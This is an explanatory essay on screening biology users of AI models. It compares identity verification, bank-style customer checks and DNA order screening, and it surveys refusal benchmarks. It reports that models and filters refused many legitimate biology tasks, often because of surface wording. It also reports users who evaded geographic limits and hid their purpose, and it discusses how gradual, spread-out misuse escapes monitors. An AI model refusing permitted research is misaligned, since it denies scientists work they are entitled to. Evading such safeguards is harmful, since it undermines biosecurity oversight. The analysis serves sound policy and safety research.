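Feldman and colleagues start by checking the user because nobody can reliably tell from a new design whether it is dangerous, but a host can still decide whether it trusts that person. Comparing the design with known pathogens will miss anything truly new, and software cannot yet reliably predict whether a sequence will be toxic or cause disease.

Feldman and colleagues also have a practical reason. A design usually has no effect until someone builds and tests it in a laboratory, which generally requires an institution or a formal collaborator, so most legitimate users would already have somebody to vouch for them. Researchers already seek approval for grants and laboratory protocols, and Feldman and colleagues therefore expect one more request to add little work. They do not measure the time it would take.

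The technical argument is about design tools and does not apply directly to a chatbot, where a classifier may only have to recognise a restricted subject.

Feldman and colleagues also softened their claim between versions, presenting user verification first as a replacement for content screening and later as an addition to it. In the first version, posted on 5 February 2026, they wrote that their framework "shifts governance from content inspection to user verification and monitoring". In the journal version of 29 April, they wrote that the framework "augments existing approaches" and that screening outputs is necessary but insufficient. They also gave more weight to the responsibility that institutions and hosts share. The three layers did not change, and both versions describe existing restrictions on content as fundamentally ill-suited to biology.

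The softer wording fits the design better, since two of the three layers monitor what users do after they gain access. A declared purpose also makes imperfect screening more useful, because the software only has to establish that a viral sequence is an odd thing for this user to be making, not that it is dangerous.

### OpenAI's life sciences programmes

OpenAI runs the main working example of the narrower version. GPT-Rosalind, its family of life sciences models, helps researchers analyse biological data, plan experiments and use specialised databases. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI limited access at launch on 16 April to qualified customers in the United States with Enterprise contracts. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported that the first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

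OpenAI's *Request access*, the application page for that preview, required organisations to show three things:

- They do legitimate scientific research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing medicine or strengthening biodefence.
- They have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who is accountable for safety.
- They give access only to people with a defined and approved need, withdraw it promptly and protect accounts from intruders.

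The person who submitted the form also had to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information. OpenAI vetted the organisation, and the organisation controlled which of its staff could use the model. This is close to the first layer of *Know your scientist*, and it also depends on how well the institution knows its own people.

OpenAI widened access to GPT-Rosalind in stages. In late May it announced a biodefence programme for vetted developers and US government partners. In June, as OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* explains, the company opened the models to eligible organisations worldwide and offered a managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. This removed April's restriction to the United States and relaxed the requirement for an Enterprise contract. On 11 September GPT-Rosalind left research preview, with published prices to take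 effect in October. Organisations still had to show public benefit, good governance and controlled access.

On 15 October, OpenAI announced sponsored access for university laboratories in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The head of a laboratory at a US university can apply even if the university has no Enterprise agreement. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a university email address does not extend one laboratory's approval to every department.

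The same page describes two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research covers frontier biology. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research, and only a limited set of Research organisations can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, even though Discovery users have a less advanced model. It appears to accept lighter monitoring of Research organisations because they have passed a harder review.

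OpenAI has a separate scheme for its mainline models, which the public also uses. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The organisation may use its access only for the purposes in its approved application. It must tell OpenAI about material changes to what it submitted, and report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. A related programme for selected institutions lets models give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks content associated with weaponisation and monitors for abuse, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

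Applicants confirm some of these controls by ticking boxes on a form. OpenAI can ask for documents before approval and at any time afterwards, and false statements breach the contract. But a ticked box is only the applicant's word that the controls are in place. The 2024 US framework for DNA suppliers had a similar weakness, because suppliers attested to their own compliance.

### Anthropic and other companies

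Anthropic moved more slowly in biology. Over the summer, its *Rare disease research grants* told applicants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. On 27 August the company offered a plan for scientists that let the head of an academic or non-profit laboratory verify their position and then add colleagues. Verification did not unlock the Fable models for biology. *Expanding support for scientists* said that biology and chemistry researchers would be limited to Opus-class models for the time being.

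At that stage Anthropic was verifying scientists but not giving them more biological help, though it promised vetted access in future. It later added a programme for approved organisations, so both companies now use institutional vetting for at least part of their biology work.

In their proposal, Feldman and colleagues name services that could introduce institutional vouching through their terms of service. These include AlphaFold Server, Google DeepMind's hosted tool for predicting protein structures, and interfaces to the ESM protein models.

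### What verification adds when nobody is refused

Verifying users can deter misuse even if a company approves every applicant, because people who have given their real names and know that the company keeps a record take a greater risk by misusing the tool. Feldman and colleagues consider this deterrent strongest against people acting alone. They cite a 2009 study of information systems misuse by D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta to support the claim that users behave differently when they know they are monitored. That study is weak evidence about people who want to cause mass harm, some of whom may not mind being caught.

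Verification is easier to defend as a means of attribution. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the activity to a person and to the institution that vouched for them, whereas an account opened with only an email address may not identify anyone. Verification also helps a company recognize a banned user who opens a new account, before any harm occurs. NTI argues more broadly that managed access provides a foundation for overseeing how people use a tool, as well as for keeping some people out.

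Verifying users in advance can also give the company a stated purpose to compare with their later behaviour. A DNA provider asks about intended use after it has found a match, when the customer already knows which sequence they need to explain. An applicant for an AI tool has to describe their work before they know which of their future requests will attract attention. If they later move to an unrelated subject, the mismatch gives the company a reason to ask questions, even when each request looks ordinary.

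How useful this is depends on how specific the statement is. OpenAI's form gives biomedical research and laboratory research support as examples of uses that can be approved, but an application that said only that would be consistent with almost anything. A narrower statement is easier to check, but an honest scientist who follows a surprising result will start to look inconsistent with it. *Know your scientist* leaves judging such cases to human reviewers and acknowledges that they may need considerable expertise in the field.

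Not all of these benefits require a full legitimacy review. Deterrence and attribution need a verified identity and good records, which a company could get from a much lighter check. For a stated purpose, the applicant must describe their work, but the company could record the description without investigating it in advance.

### Verified users with bad intentions

The obvious objection is that a person can pass every check and then misuse the access. A government could set up a front institution, or a scientist with a real job and a good record could gradually test what the tool allows.

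Feldman and colleagues accept both possibilities, but reply that verification is meant to make misuse harder and discourage lone actors, and that no access control fully solves the problem of insiders. They compare front institutions to a problem in banking, where investigators have found ways to detect well-resourced clients who hide behind complex ownership. They rely on continued monitoring to deter insiders, along with the prospect that a scientist who is caught will lose reputation and access.

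Feldman and colleagues also changed their reply on insiders between versions. In February, they conceded that "detecting slow, careful misuse remains challenging". In April, they replaced those words with the claim that careful misuse carries consequences for reputation and access. But those consequences follow only if somebody notices the misuse, so the new reply doesn't address the difficulty of detecting it.

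A malicious insider can pass an upfront check, but they can also get past a system that waits for flags, and that system may not know their name, employer or stated project. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the users whom the company blocked had evaded its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Checking their identity and institution at the start would probably have made it harder for them to hide their location. It would have done less to reveal their purpose, and Anthropic acted because of their behaviour after they gained access.

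## The case for a light check on everyone and a full review on some

Checking who a user is takes much less work than judging why they want something. A user can complete an identity check in a few minutes, but a legitimacy review needs a person who can read a research plan and tell whether the user's question fits it. People who favour a mixed design therefore conclude that a company should check everyone's identity and review legitimacy only when a user's request, account or choice of model gives some reason to.

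A verified name could be useful for any account, but a research plan is useful only if someone has a reason to read it, and most users never ask about anything dangerous.

DNA companies already do a light check on everyone and a full review on some. Banks do something similar on a far larger scale, and there is much more evidence about how well their approach works.

### How banks check their customers

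The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries created in 1989. It can't make law, but its members write its recommendations into their own. Under the recommendations that FATF (2012) issued and has amended since, countries should forbid anonymous accounts and require a bank to do four things for every customer:

1. Identify the customer and verify the identity from reliable, independent documents or data.
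2. Find out who ultimately owns or controls the customer, if it is a company or a trust.
3. Understand the purpose of the account.
4. Keep checking that transactions fit what the bank knows about the customer.

Even the basic check therefore covers purpose, which DNA companies ask about only after a match. For low-risk customers, though, FATF lets a bank infer the purpose from the type of account.

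These duties apply to every customer, but the bank decides how thoroughly to check each one based on risk. FATF's examples of higher risk include a company with an unusually complex ownership structure, a country under United Nations sanctions, and private banking. For these, the bank might ask where the money came from, require a senior manager to approve the relationship, and monitor the account more closely. Banks must run some extra checks on foreign customers who hold or have held prominent public positions, regardless of their transactions.

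When the risk is low and it doesn't suspect wrongdoing, a bank may open an account first and verify the customer's identity later, such as when transactions pass a set amount. FATF (2025) revised its standards in February 2025 to encourage simpler checks, noting that about 1.4 billion people still have no bank account. In June it issued guidance that includes tiered checks on customers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025).

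A bank that suspects money comes from crime or is linked to terrorism must promptly report this to a national financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports and passes on the results. The bank must not tell the customer. If further questions would alert the customer, the bank can file the report without asking them. A DNA provider, by contrast, tells the customer about the match and asks for an explanation.

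National rules also set fixed thresholds for reporting. In the United States, banks must generally report any cash deposit over $10,000 and any suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

### How useful the alerts are

Most alerts from banks' monitoring software are false positives. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), which drew on industry data and 63 interviews, put the share at between about 70% and 95%. Only 2% to 10% of alerts led to a report. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which found that about 10% of such reports were likely to have immediate value to investigators. Former senior law enforcement officials interviewed for a 2019 study put the figure at 1% to 2%.

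American figures are similar. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an advocacy group for banks, found that participants reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. Multiplying these rates suggests that roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up inquiry. This estimate is rough because staff start some reports without an alert, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

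Other measures look much better. ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication, cites figures from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US agency that receives the reports. Over two years, more than 87% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch recommended for prosecution had a related filing. In fiscal year 2024, 16% to 40% of FBI investigations were linked to a filing, depending on the crime. But financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million cash reports that year, so many suspects will have a filing whether or not it helped to catch them. FinCEN has also claimed effectiveness of over 90%, but the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that this was the share of surveyed law enforcement officials who said they valued the data.

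The low figures measure how often an alert or report is worth the time spent on it. The high figures suggest that investigators who already have a suspect often find something on file. This is better evidence for a mixed design that keeps records on everyone than for one that relies on automated alerts to choose whom to review.

Redhead thinks the alerts perform badly mainly because the task is hard. Banks search for money laundering without knowing quite what it looks like in their data, and they rarely find out whether they were right, because successful launderers don't call the bank as fraud victims do. Each bank also sees only its own part of a scheme. Alerts from staff who deal with customers do much better, and Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50% to 60% of them led to a report.

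Incentives make the problem worse. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes "defensive" reports, which protect a bank from its regulator but are unlikely to help the police. Reports also take a long time. Consumer Finance Monitor cites a 2024 survey by the Bank Policy Institute in which one suspicious activity report took an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate. The institute has an interest in a high number, but even FinCEN's estimate of about two hours is a lot of time per case. Banks can't limit alerts to the number their staff can review, because FinCEN has fined some for doing so.

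FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026) describes a proposed rule, published in April, that would judge banks on effectiveness instead of "mere technical compliance". The rule would also direct more resources to higher-risk customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that FinCEN expressly accepts no programme can catch every suspicious transaction.

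### What carries over to AI queries

An AI company would share several of the banks' difficulties. It rarely learns what a user did with an answer, so it has few confirmed cases it can use to improve its flags. It sees only the conversations on its own service. People who intend serious biological harm are presumably much rarer than money launderers, so even if its detector were as good as a bank's, a higher share of its flags would probably be false alarms.

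In other ways an AI company is better placed than a bank. A bank sees amounts, dates and names, while an AI company can read the question and the answer. Like a bank, it can also notice when customers depart from their own normal behaviour, which Redhead considers easier than recognising crime. If customers stated a purpose, the company could compare their behaviour with it.

The legal arrangements for banks wouldn't automatically cover AI companies. FATF wants countries to protect banks that report a suspicion in good faith, and to give them a single office to report to. A government that wanted AI companies to report biology users in the same way would have to decide who receives the reports, what protection the companies get, and whether they should keep the reports secret from users. Secrecy would fit poorly with a review that begins by asking the user for an explanation.

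### Two proposals for AI

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's thinking on access restrictions, which borrows from banking and gene synthesis. The company first decides which uses of a dual-use capability it will allow. A user who wants access may have to submit a statement of intended use, much as researchers at many institutions submit protocols for dual-use work. The company could then ask for government ID, check the user against news reports and lists of known terrorists, and search the user's past queries for signs that they might try to undermine the safeguards.

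After approving a user, the company keeps checking that their queries match the stated purpose and looks for signals that banks use, such as a sudden rise in activity or a change in who owns the account. It also penalises attempts to avoid monitoring. Shah and colleagues give the example of bank customers who split transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, until the law made this a crime. An AI company would find this rule harder to copy, because people routinely divide a research problem into smaller questions for honest reasons.

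Shah and colleagues describe two ways to connect the review to the model. The company could release the capable model widely and check a user's permission only when it detects an attempt to use the dual-use capability. More people could then use the model, and the check would still apply if someone bypassed the model's trained refusals. But someone who escaped detection would never face the check. Alternatively, the company could give most people a version without the capability and let approved users reach the full model through a separate, secured connection. The company would then not have to detect each attempt, as long as the public version lacks the capability. In 2025, Shah and colleagues reported that researchers still disagreed about whether existing methods remove knowledge from a trained model or only suppress it.

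They cite the US guidance as recommending that gene synthesis companies verify customers' legitimacy in addition to screening orders, but they don't mention that a match triggers the review. Of their two arrangements, the permission check is much closer to what DNA providers do, and the separate model is closer to the rule for benchtop synthesisers.

*BioTIER* instead bases its tiers on content. Models would refuse nearly everyone on a narrow set of topics, such as assessing whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic. The only exception would be for researchers who test whether developers have successfully removed the material, and who pass additional in-depth vetting. The middle tier, for verified scientists, includes detailed information on general methods of engineering viruses. Everything else stays open, and *BioTIER* holds that models should never refuse to discuss basic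 or widely known facts, even about dangerous subjects.

Refusing the worst content to nearly everyone makes the legitimacy review less critical, because a reviewer who wrongly approves someone gives them access to nothing above the middle tier. The policy does burden the few scientists with a good reason to ask for more. *BioTIER* acknowledges that the middle tier would still be hard to run, because users can share or fake credentials, institutions vary in how well they supervise research, and intent is harder to verify than identity.

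Neither proposal would check every user's identity. Shah and colleagues would vet people who want a dual-use capability, and *BioTIER* requires no credentials in its open tier. The idea of checking everyone comes from banks and DNA companies. FATF's concession for low-risk customers suggests a milder version, in which people could start with an email address and verify their identity once they pass some level of use.

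### What should trigger the full review

A company could start a full review because of a query, the model's capability, the tool a user requests or the user's profile.

A review triggered by a query affects the fewest people, but it interrupts their work and misses any harmful project that looks ordinary.

If a model's capability triggers the review, the company tests the model before release and, if it is capable enough, reviews everyone who wants to use it. Nobody has to recognise a dangerous question, but the company has to judge correctly what the model can do, and it also reviews people who want the stronger model for harmless work.

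Requests for tools are easier to detect than harmful intent, since software can record with certainty that a user has asked to run a protein design program. Shah and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the user's own data. They suggest that an internal team might have to test the data first, so that nobody can add dual-use capabilities without oversight. A review triggered only by tool requests would miss someone who needs only advice.

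Banks usually start with a customer's profile, but many of the risk factors they use would work badly in science. FATF lists non-resident customers as potentially higher risk, and many honest biologists work outside their home countries. Profiles can also make a company too relaxed. FATF treats public bodies and listed companies as potentially lower risk, but the people in Anthropic's case studies were working scientists. FATF also warns that a customer who needs only a simple identity check does not necessarily need less monitoring. OpenAI's lighter monitoring of the organisations it has vetted most thoroughly does not fit well with that advice.

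A company can combine these triggers, and the combination affects whether its design counts as up-front or risk-triggered. Suppose a service has a million users and 2,000 of them apply for its biology model. The company reviews all 2,000 before they ask that model anything, so for them verification is up-front. The other 998,000 never face a full review. Across the whole service, verification is risk-triggered, because applying for access suggests a higher risk and triggers the review. OpenAI's gate on GPT-Rosalind works roughly like this.

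Supporters of both simpler designs could therefore accept such a gate, but they would still disagree about the people who never apply. An application can't be overlooked the way a suspicious query can, but someone who can get what they need from the general model has no reason to apply. The gate's protection depends on how much the two models differ.

### Objections from both sides

People who prefer to wait for a flag can object that a universal identity check intrudes on everyone and adds little safety, because it does not show why anyone is asking. Shah and colleagues themselves list privacy and the friction of KYC checks as reasons a company might choose not to use background information about its users. The company could instead wait to check a user's identity until a flag gives it a reason to.

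The best reply is that an anonymous user who is flagged and then asked for a passport can abandon the account and open another. A verified name on every account makes a ban harder to escape and lets the company connect activity across accounts. The benefit depends on how often dangerous users return to the same service and how easily they can borrow someone else's identity. The banking record doesn't settle how large it would be. Redhead cites an estimate that authorities recover less than 1% of the proceeds of crime, but nobody knows how much more criminals would keep if banks still allowed anonymous accounts.

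People who want full verification in advance object instead that under the mixed design a trigger still determines who gets a serious review, and everyone it misses has passed only an identity check. Banks can count their false alarms, but they have no comparable count of the launderers who never set off an alert. An AI company would be equally unsure how many dangerous users it had missed.

Adding triggers would catch some of these people, but it would also send more honest users to review. A company with too few reviewers would then have to keep people waiting or approve them with little scrutiny. If regulators punished the company for each missed case, it would have the same reason as a bank to flag users to protect itself, and the full review would no longer be limited to a few people.

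## Whether a flagged query can do the work of a matched sequence

A DNA provider that finds a match still doesn't know why the customer wants the sequence. A vaccine developer and someone planning an attack could order the same viral gene, and the software would treat both orders alike. The match is useful because it picks out a few orders worth asking about. If an AI company waits for a flag before it reviews a user, the flag has to be about as selective as a sequence match.

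### What the software examines

A DNA order is an unusually good place to look for signs of misuse. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from a US think tank, describes an assessment of more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. None was as promising as synthetic DNA, partly because a sequence is much better evidence of intent than ordinary laboratory equipment. Unlike a pipette seller, a DNA provider learns whether the buyer wants a piece of smallpox or the gene for a fluorescent protein.

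A question to a chatbot falls somewhere between the two.

| | Sequence match | Query flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the software examines | The exact sequence the customer will receive | The wording of a question or answer, sometimes with files and earlier messages |
| What it compares this with | A database of known sequences | Patterns learned from written rules and examples |
| Whether there is a right answer | Usually, if everyone uses the same database and matching rule | Mainly for the most explicit requests |
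| How much depends on context | Little for the match, a lot for the decision to ship | A lot for both the flag and the decision to answer |
| How much one item reveals | Part of a physical product, sometimes most of it | Often very little of the project |

AI companies have something like a reference list. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. For the August update to Fable 5, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

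Companies can disagree about what the rules should be. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a test of AI agents on biology tasks, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) point out that no single pattern of refusals is correct, because the acceptable level of risk depends on laws, values and who can use the service. Two DNA providers with the same database and matching rule should agree on whether an order matches, even if they disagree about whether to ship it.

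When a query or its answer contains a sequence, the AI company can compare that sequence with a database, as a DNA provider would. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends doing this for both prompts and generated sequences, and checking for hazardous function as well as similarity. The analogy with gene synthesis checks is therefore closer for software that designs proteins than for a chatbot that explains immunology.

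### Where sequence matching fails

Feldman and colleagues point out that sequence matching can miss new designs because it depends on resemblance to known hazards. Proteins with rather different sequences can have the same function. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which screening software did not reliably detect AI-designed variants of hazardous proteins. After the researchers disclosed the problem, revised software did substantially better. The researchers still expect advances in protein design to require stronger tools soon.

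As ordinary research adds sequences from relatives of dangerous pathogens to the databases, a close match can also become weaker evidence that an order is dangerous.

Many failures have simpler causes. The people behind IFP's guide had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome shipped to their coworking office without being asked any questions. A 2025 study suggested that many providers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Its method was hotly debated, but IFP reports that several unpublished studies involving industry and government support the general finding that current screening is inadequate against determined people. IFP wants 90% of providers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests by 2030.

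These findings are a stronger criticism of how companies screen than of matching itself. A provider that doesn't screen orders can start screening them, and someone can add a missing sequence to a database. But AI companies shouldn't assume that DNA screening catches nearly everything. No one knows how often it would catch real attackers, because there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

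### Identical words from different people

Wybitul's grey-zone query, "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?", could come from a student on a vaccine course or from someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. The text contains nothing that distinguishes the two, so a better classifier wouldn't help.

The classifier could use earlier messages in which the student may have mentioned a lecture or a textbook, but the user wrote those too. Wybitul notes that people can invent this kind of context, and that models trained to respond to it have proved easy to mislead.

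Even a full description of the work may not show whether its purpose is harmful. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine is meant to protect against. Scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A description of the work at that stage could sound alarming even though the purpose was medical.

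When a request is openly hazardous, such as one for practical help in making a pathogen more harmful, a classifier can catch it from the wording. For a grey-zone query, a classifier can recognise the subject, and the company can decide that it calls for a review. The flag will then apply to everyone who works on that subject.

Other questions are a concern only in combination. An expert who read any one of them would see nothing unusual, and some might not concern a sensitive subject at all. A trigger that checks one query at a time can't detect them. A company would need a record of the user's earlier queries, and might still not recognise the pattern.

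A sequence match doesn't show whether a customer is honest either. But relatively few laboratories need sequences from listed agents, so a provider can question them all. How antibodies recognise viruses is a large part of immunology, so a flag on that subject would pick out far more people.

### How well AI services recognise hazardous requests

In 2026, three groups published tests of how AI models respond to biology requests. The tests measured refusals, not flags for review, although many refusals came from automated filters that could have triggered a review instead. A company might flag queries for review more readily than it refuses them, because a user who passes the review can still get an answer.

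The strictest models refuse nearly all openly hazardous requests. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 requests that explicitly aimed to increase harm, asked for practical steps and gave no medical or defensive reason. They sent each one five times to 19 models. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time, and seven of those refused every time. Three others refused almost nothing. These results show that models can be built to recognise such requests, but not every developer has done so.

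*BioTIER* used a larger and more varied set. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts: 249 on the most dangerous subjects, 149 on dual-use research and 144 on biology that models should discuss freely. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. Across the models, refusal rates for the two hazardous sets combined ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%.

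Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, answering only 3.6% of the hazardous prompts. It also refused 23.7% of the prompts it should have answered, the worst result of any model. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of them also answered most of the hazardous ones. The mistaken refusals by Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 clustered around subjects near the boundary between harmless and hazardous, such as basic questions about virology or biosafety, so these models weren't avoiding all biology.

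*BioTIER* counts a refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct because the model has no evidence that the user is a verified scientist. If the same prompt came from a scientist with approved access, the model should answer it. A high score therefore shows that a service can recognise restricted subjects, which is what Wybitul's scheme needs, but not that it can recognise people who intend harm.

### When strict filters catch nothing more

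Weidener and colleagues' main test shows what can happen when a company makes a filter stricter. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set described the same task but named different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and one from a listed agent or toxin. They told every model that it was a helpful research assistant and gave it no credentials to consider.

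To compare models, Weidener and colleagues used a measure called Youden's J. Here it is the share of tasks refused in the highest-risk group minus the share refused in the harmless group:

*J* = refusals of highest-risk tasks − refusals of harmless tasks

A model would score 1 if it refused every highest-risk task and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refused both groups equally often, for example by refusing everything or nothing.

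| Model | Harmless tasks refused | Highest-risk tasks refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless tasks as Opus 4.6, but both refused all of the highest-risk tasks. A company that measured only the share of hazardous requests refused would have seen no difference between the two models.

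Refusal rates also depended on the task, and generally rose as tasks came closer to making something usable. Across four Claude models, services refused about 10% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless human protein, but almost 84% of requests to design an enzyme around one. Refusing more design requests may be a sensible precaution when the target is dangerous, but here it mostly affected people working on ordinary proteins.

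In this test, however, Youden's J measures only how well a service recognises listed targets, much as sequence screening does. Weidener and colleagues put a task in the highest-risk group if its target came from an agent on the federal list, required the highest level of biological containment or had a toxin label in a protein database. One task in the group is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and someone developing an antidote might want such a protein. A service that refused every task in the group would get a perfect score even if every user was developing a treatment.

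### Hazards that are not in the wording

A query can sound ordinary while the data that accompanies it is dangerous. Wintermute and colleagues had 14 experts write 46 fictional tasks in which the hazard became clear only from analysing biological data. They also adapted 61 routine tasks from published research. They gave both sets to 16 combinations of a model and the agent software that lets it use files and tools, and ran each task three times.

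The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. One routine task asked for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research, and the word "toxin" alone could set off a filter.

The two refusal rates had a correlation of 0.91 across the combinations. Systems that refused more of the hazardous tasks mostly refused more of everything. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters were reacting to surface wording rather than the biology.

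The test was designed to expose this weakness, so its rates don't describe everyday use. The routine tasks often contained alarming words, while the experts had tried to keep obvious ones out of the hazardous tasks. Wintermute and colleagues also say that a careful company might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Still, a filter that understood the biology should have done better on the hazardous set than on the routine one.

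Asking the models to judge the tasks instead of carrying them out helped a little. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when the tasks were ordinary requests. But in one of these tests, GPT-5.5 also rejected about 20% of routine tasks, on top of the 40% that its provider's filter had already blocked. The filters blocked so many requests that few were left for the models to judge, and Wintermute and colleagues call the results preliminary.

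Whether a model refuses can also be a poor guide to how risky its output is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, a test that showed this for generated protein sequences. A company that wants to know whether a design is dangerous has to examine the design, and it then faces the same difficulty as a DNA provider with an unfamiliar sequence.

### Blind spots and moving filters

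An average refusal rate can hide a large gap in one subject. In *BioTIER*, a single subject accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four best models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. SecureBio doesn't name the subject for safety reasons. Different companies' models can evidently have the same gap, so a second company's filter is not always an independent check.

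Filters also change without notice. SecureBio tested four leading models in May and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Grok 4.20's fell by 12 percentage points, and only Claude Opus 4.8's stayed steady. Gemini's answers to harmless prompts hardly changed, which suggests that a company can sometimes catch more hazardous prompts without burdening more people.

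False-positive rates are even harder to compare between tests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of harmless protein-design tasks in *RefusalBench*, but at most about 2% of the harmless prompts in *BioTIER*, which are generally shorter and more conceptual. A service can therefore work well for students and badly for protein engineers. The 0.5% rate that Wybitul cited in 2025 for Constitutional Classifiers isn't comparable with either figure, because it came from an earlier filter and was measured across queries in general.

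The companies' documents explain their choices in more detail than their misses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes two layers of biology filters on Fable 5. The first layer, which Anthropic has put on all its recent frontier models, detects harmful chemical and biological use. The second, added for Fable 5, triggers on biology and chemistry as topics. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

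Anthropic's decision to add topic filters is evidence about grey-zone queries. As the possible harm grew, the company did not rely only on filters for harmful use, and at first blocked almost the whole subject. Even in the August update, it deliberately kept a safety margin in which the classifier blocks requests that are very likely benign. Anthropic said that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but published no miss rate with the announcement. The 85% cut in switches to a weaker model doesn't show whether the filter also began to miss more.

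Newer models may handle context better. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when a risk came from the wider context instead of an explicit request, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests. The result was not specific to biology, but it suggests that some of the errors earlier models made on the three benchmarks are temporary.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a June 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work. It recommends that companies publish results on shared tests, broken down by type of biological risk, and false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends separate results for each major version of a service, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to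 different users.

### Following a user over time

Wintermute and colleagues expect harmful projects to need many exchanges with a model, alternating with laboratory results. A company that looks at a longer record of a user's exchanges therefore has more chances to notice such a project.

If a filter misses a third of openly hazardous requests at random, it will miss five in a row only about 0.4% of the time ((1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.004), so a company is likely to flag a user who makes several. But *BioTIER*'s unnamed subject shows that misses are not always random. If a model answers every question on a subject, asking five of them produces no more flags than asking one.

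A longer record is more useful for finding patterns that no single query contains. In the third layer of Feldman and colleagues' scheme, a reviewer looks for these patterns across the whole account and doesn't have to decide whether any one question was dangerous.

Monitoring a conversation requires only the messages in it. The company can notice when a user moves gradually from general questions to specific, practical ones, and act before giving the next answer. But it can't connect that conversation to other conversations.

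A company can make those connections by monitoring an account, but only if it stores what the user asks. Natural20, a newsletter, reported in June that Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring on Fable 5. Many research projects last much longer, so even a careful reviewer may see only part of one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that logs are only as useful as the processes for reviewing them.

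The company also needs to know that the same person is using the account throughout. Questions from several people sharing an account may form a pattern that none of them intended, and the company may see no pattern if one person uses several accounts. Feldman and colleagues argue that identity checks alone can't detect gradual misuse, and that monitoring alone can't trace misuse to a person.

Checking who a user is only after a flag appears may be too late if the project is spread across harmless questions. A company can react to an openly hazardous question without knowing who asked it, but to recognise a project built from harmless ones, it must be able to link them reliably. People who want to rely on account-level flags therefore have a reason to accept a light identity check in advance, at least for users who do a lot of biology.

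Honest researchers also ask questions that build on one another. A virologist's queries would move steadily from background reading to experimental detail, and several might be wrongly flagged along the way. A reviewer would struggle to interpret the account's history without a stated purpose to compare it with.

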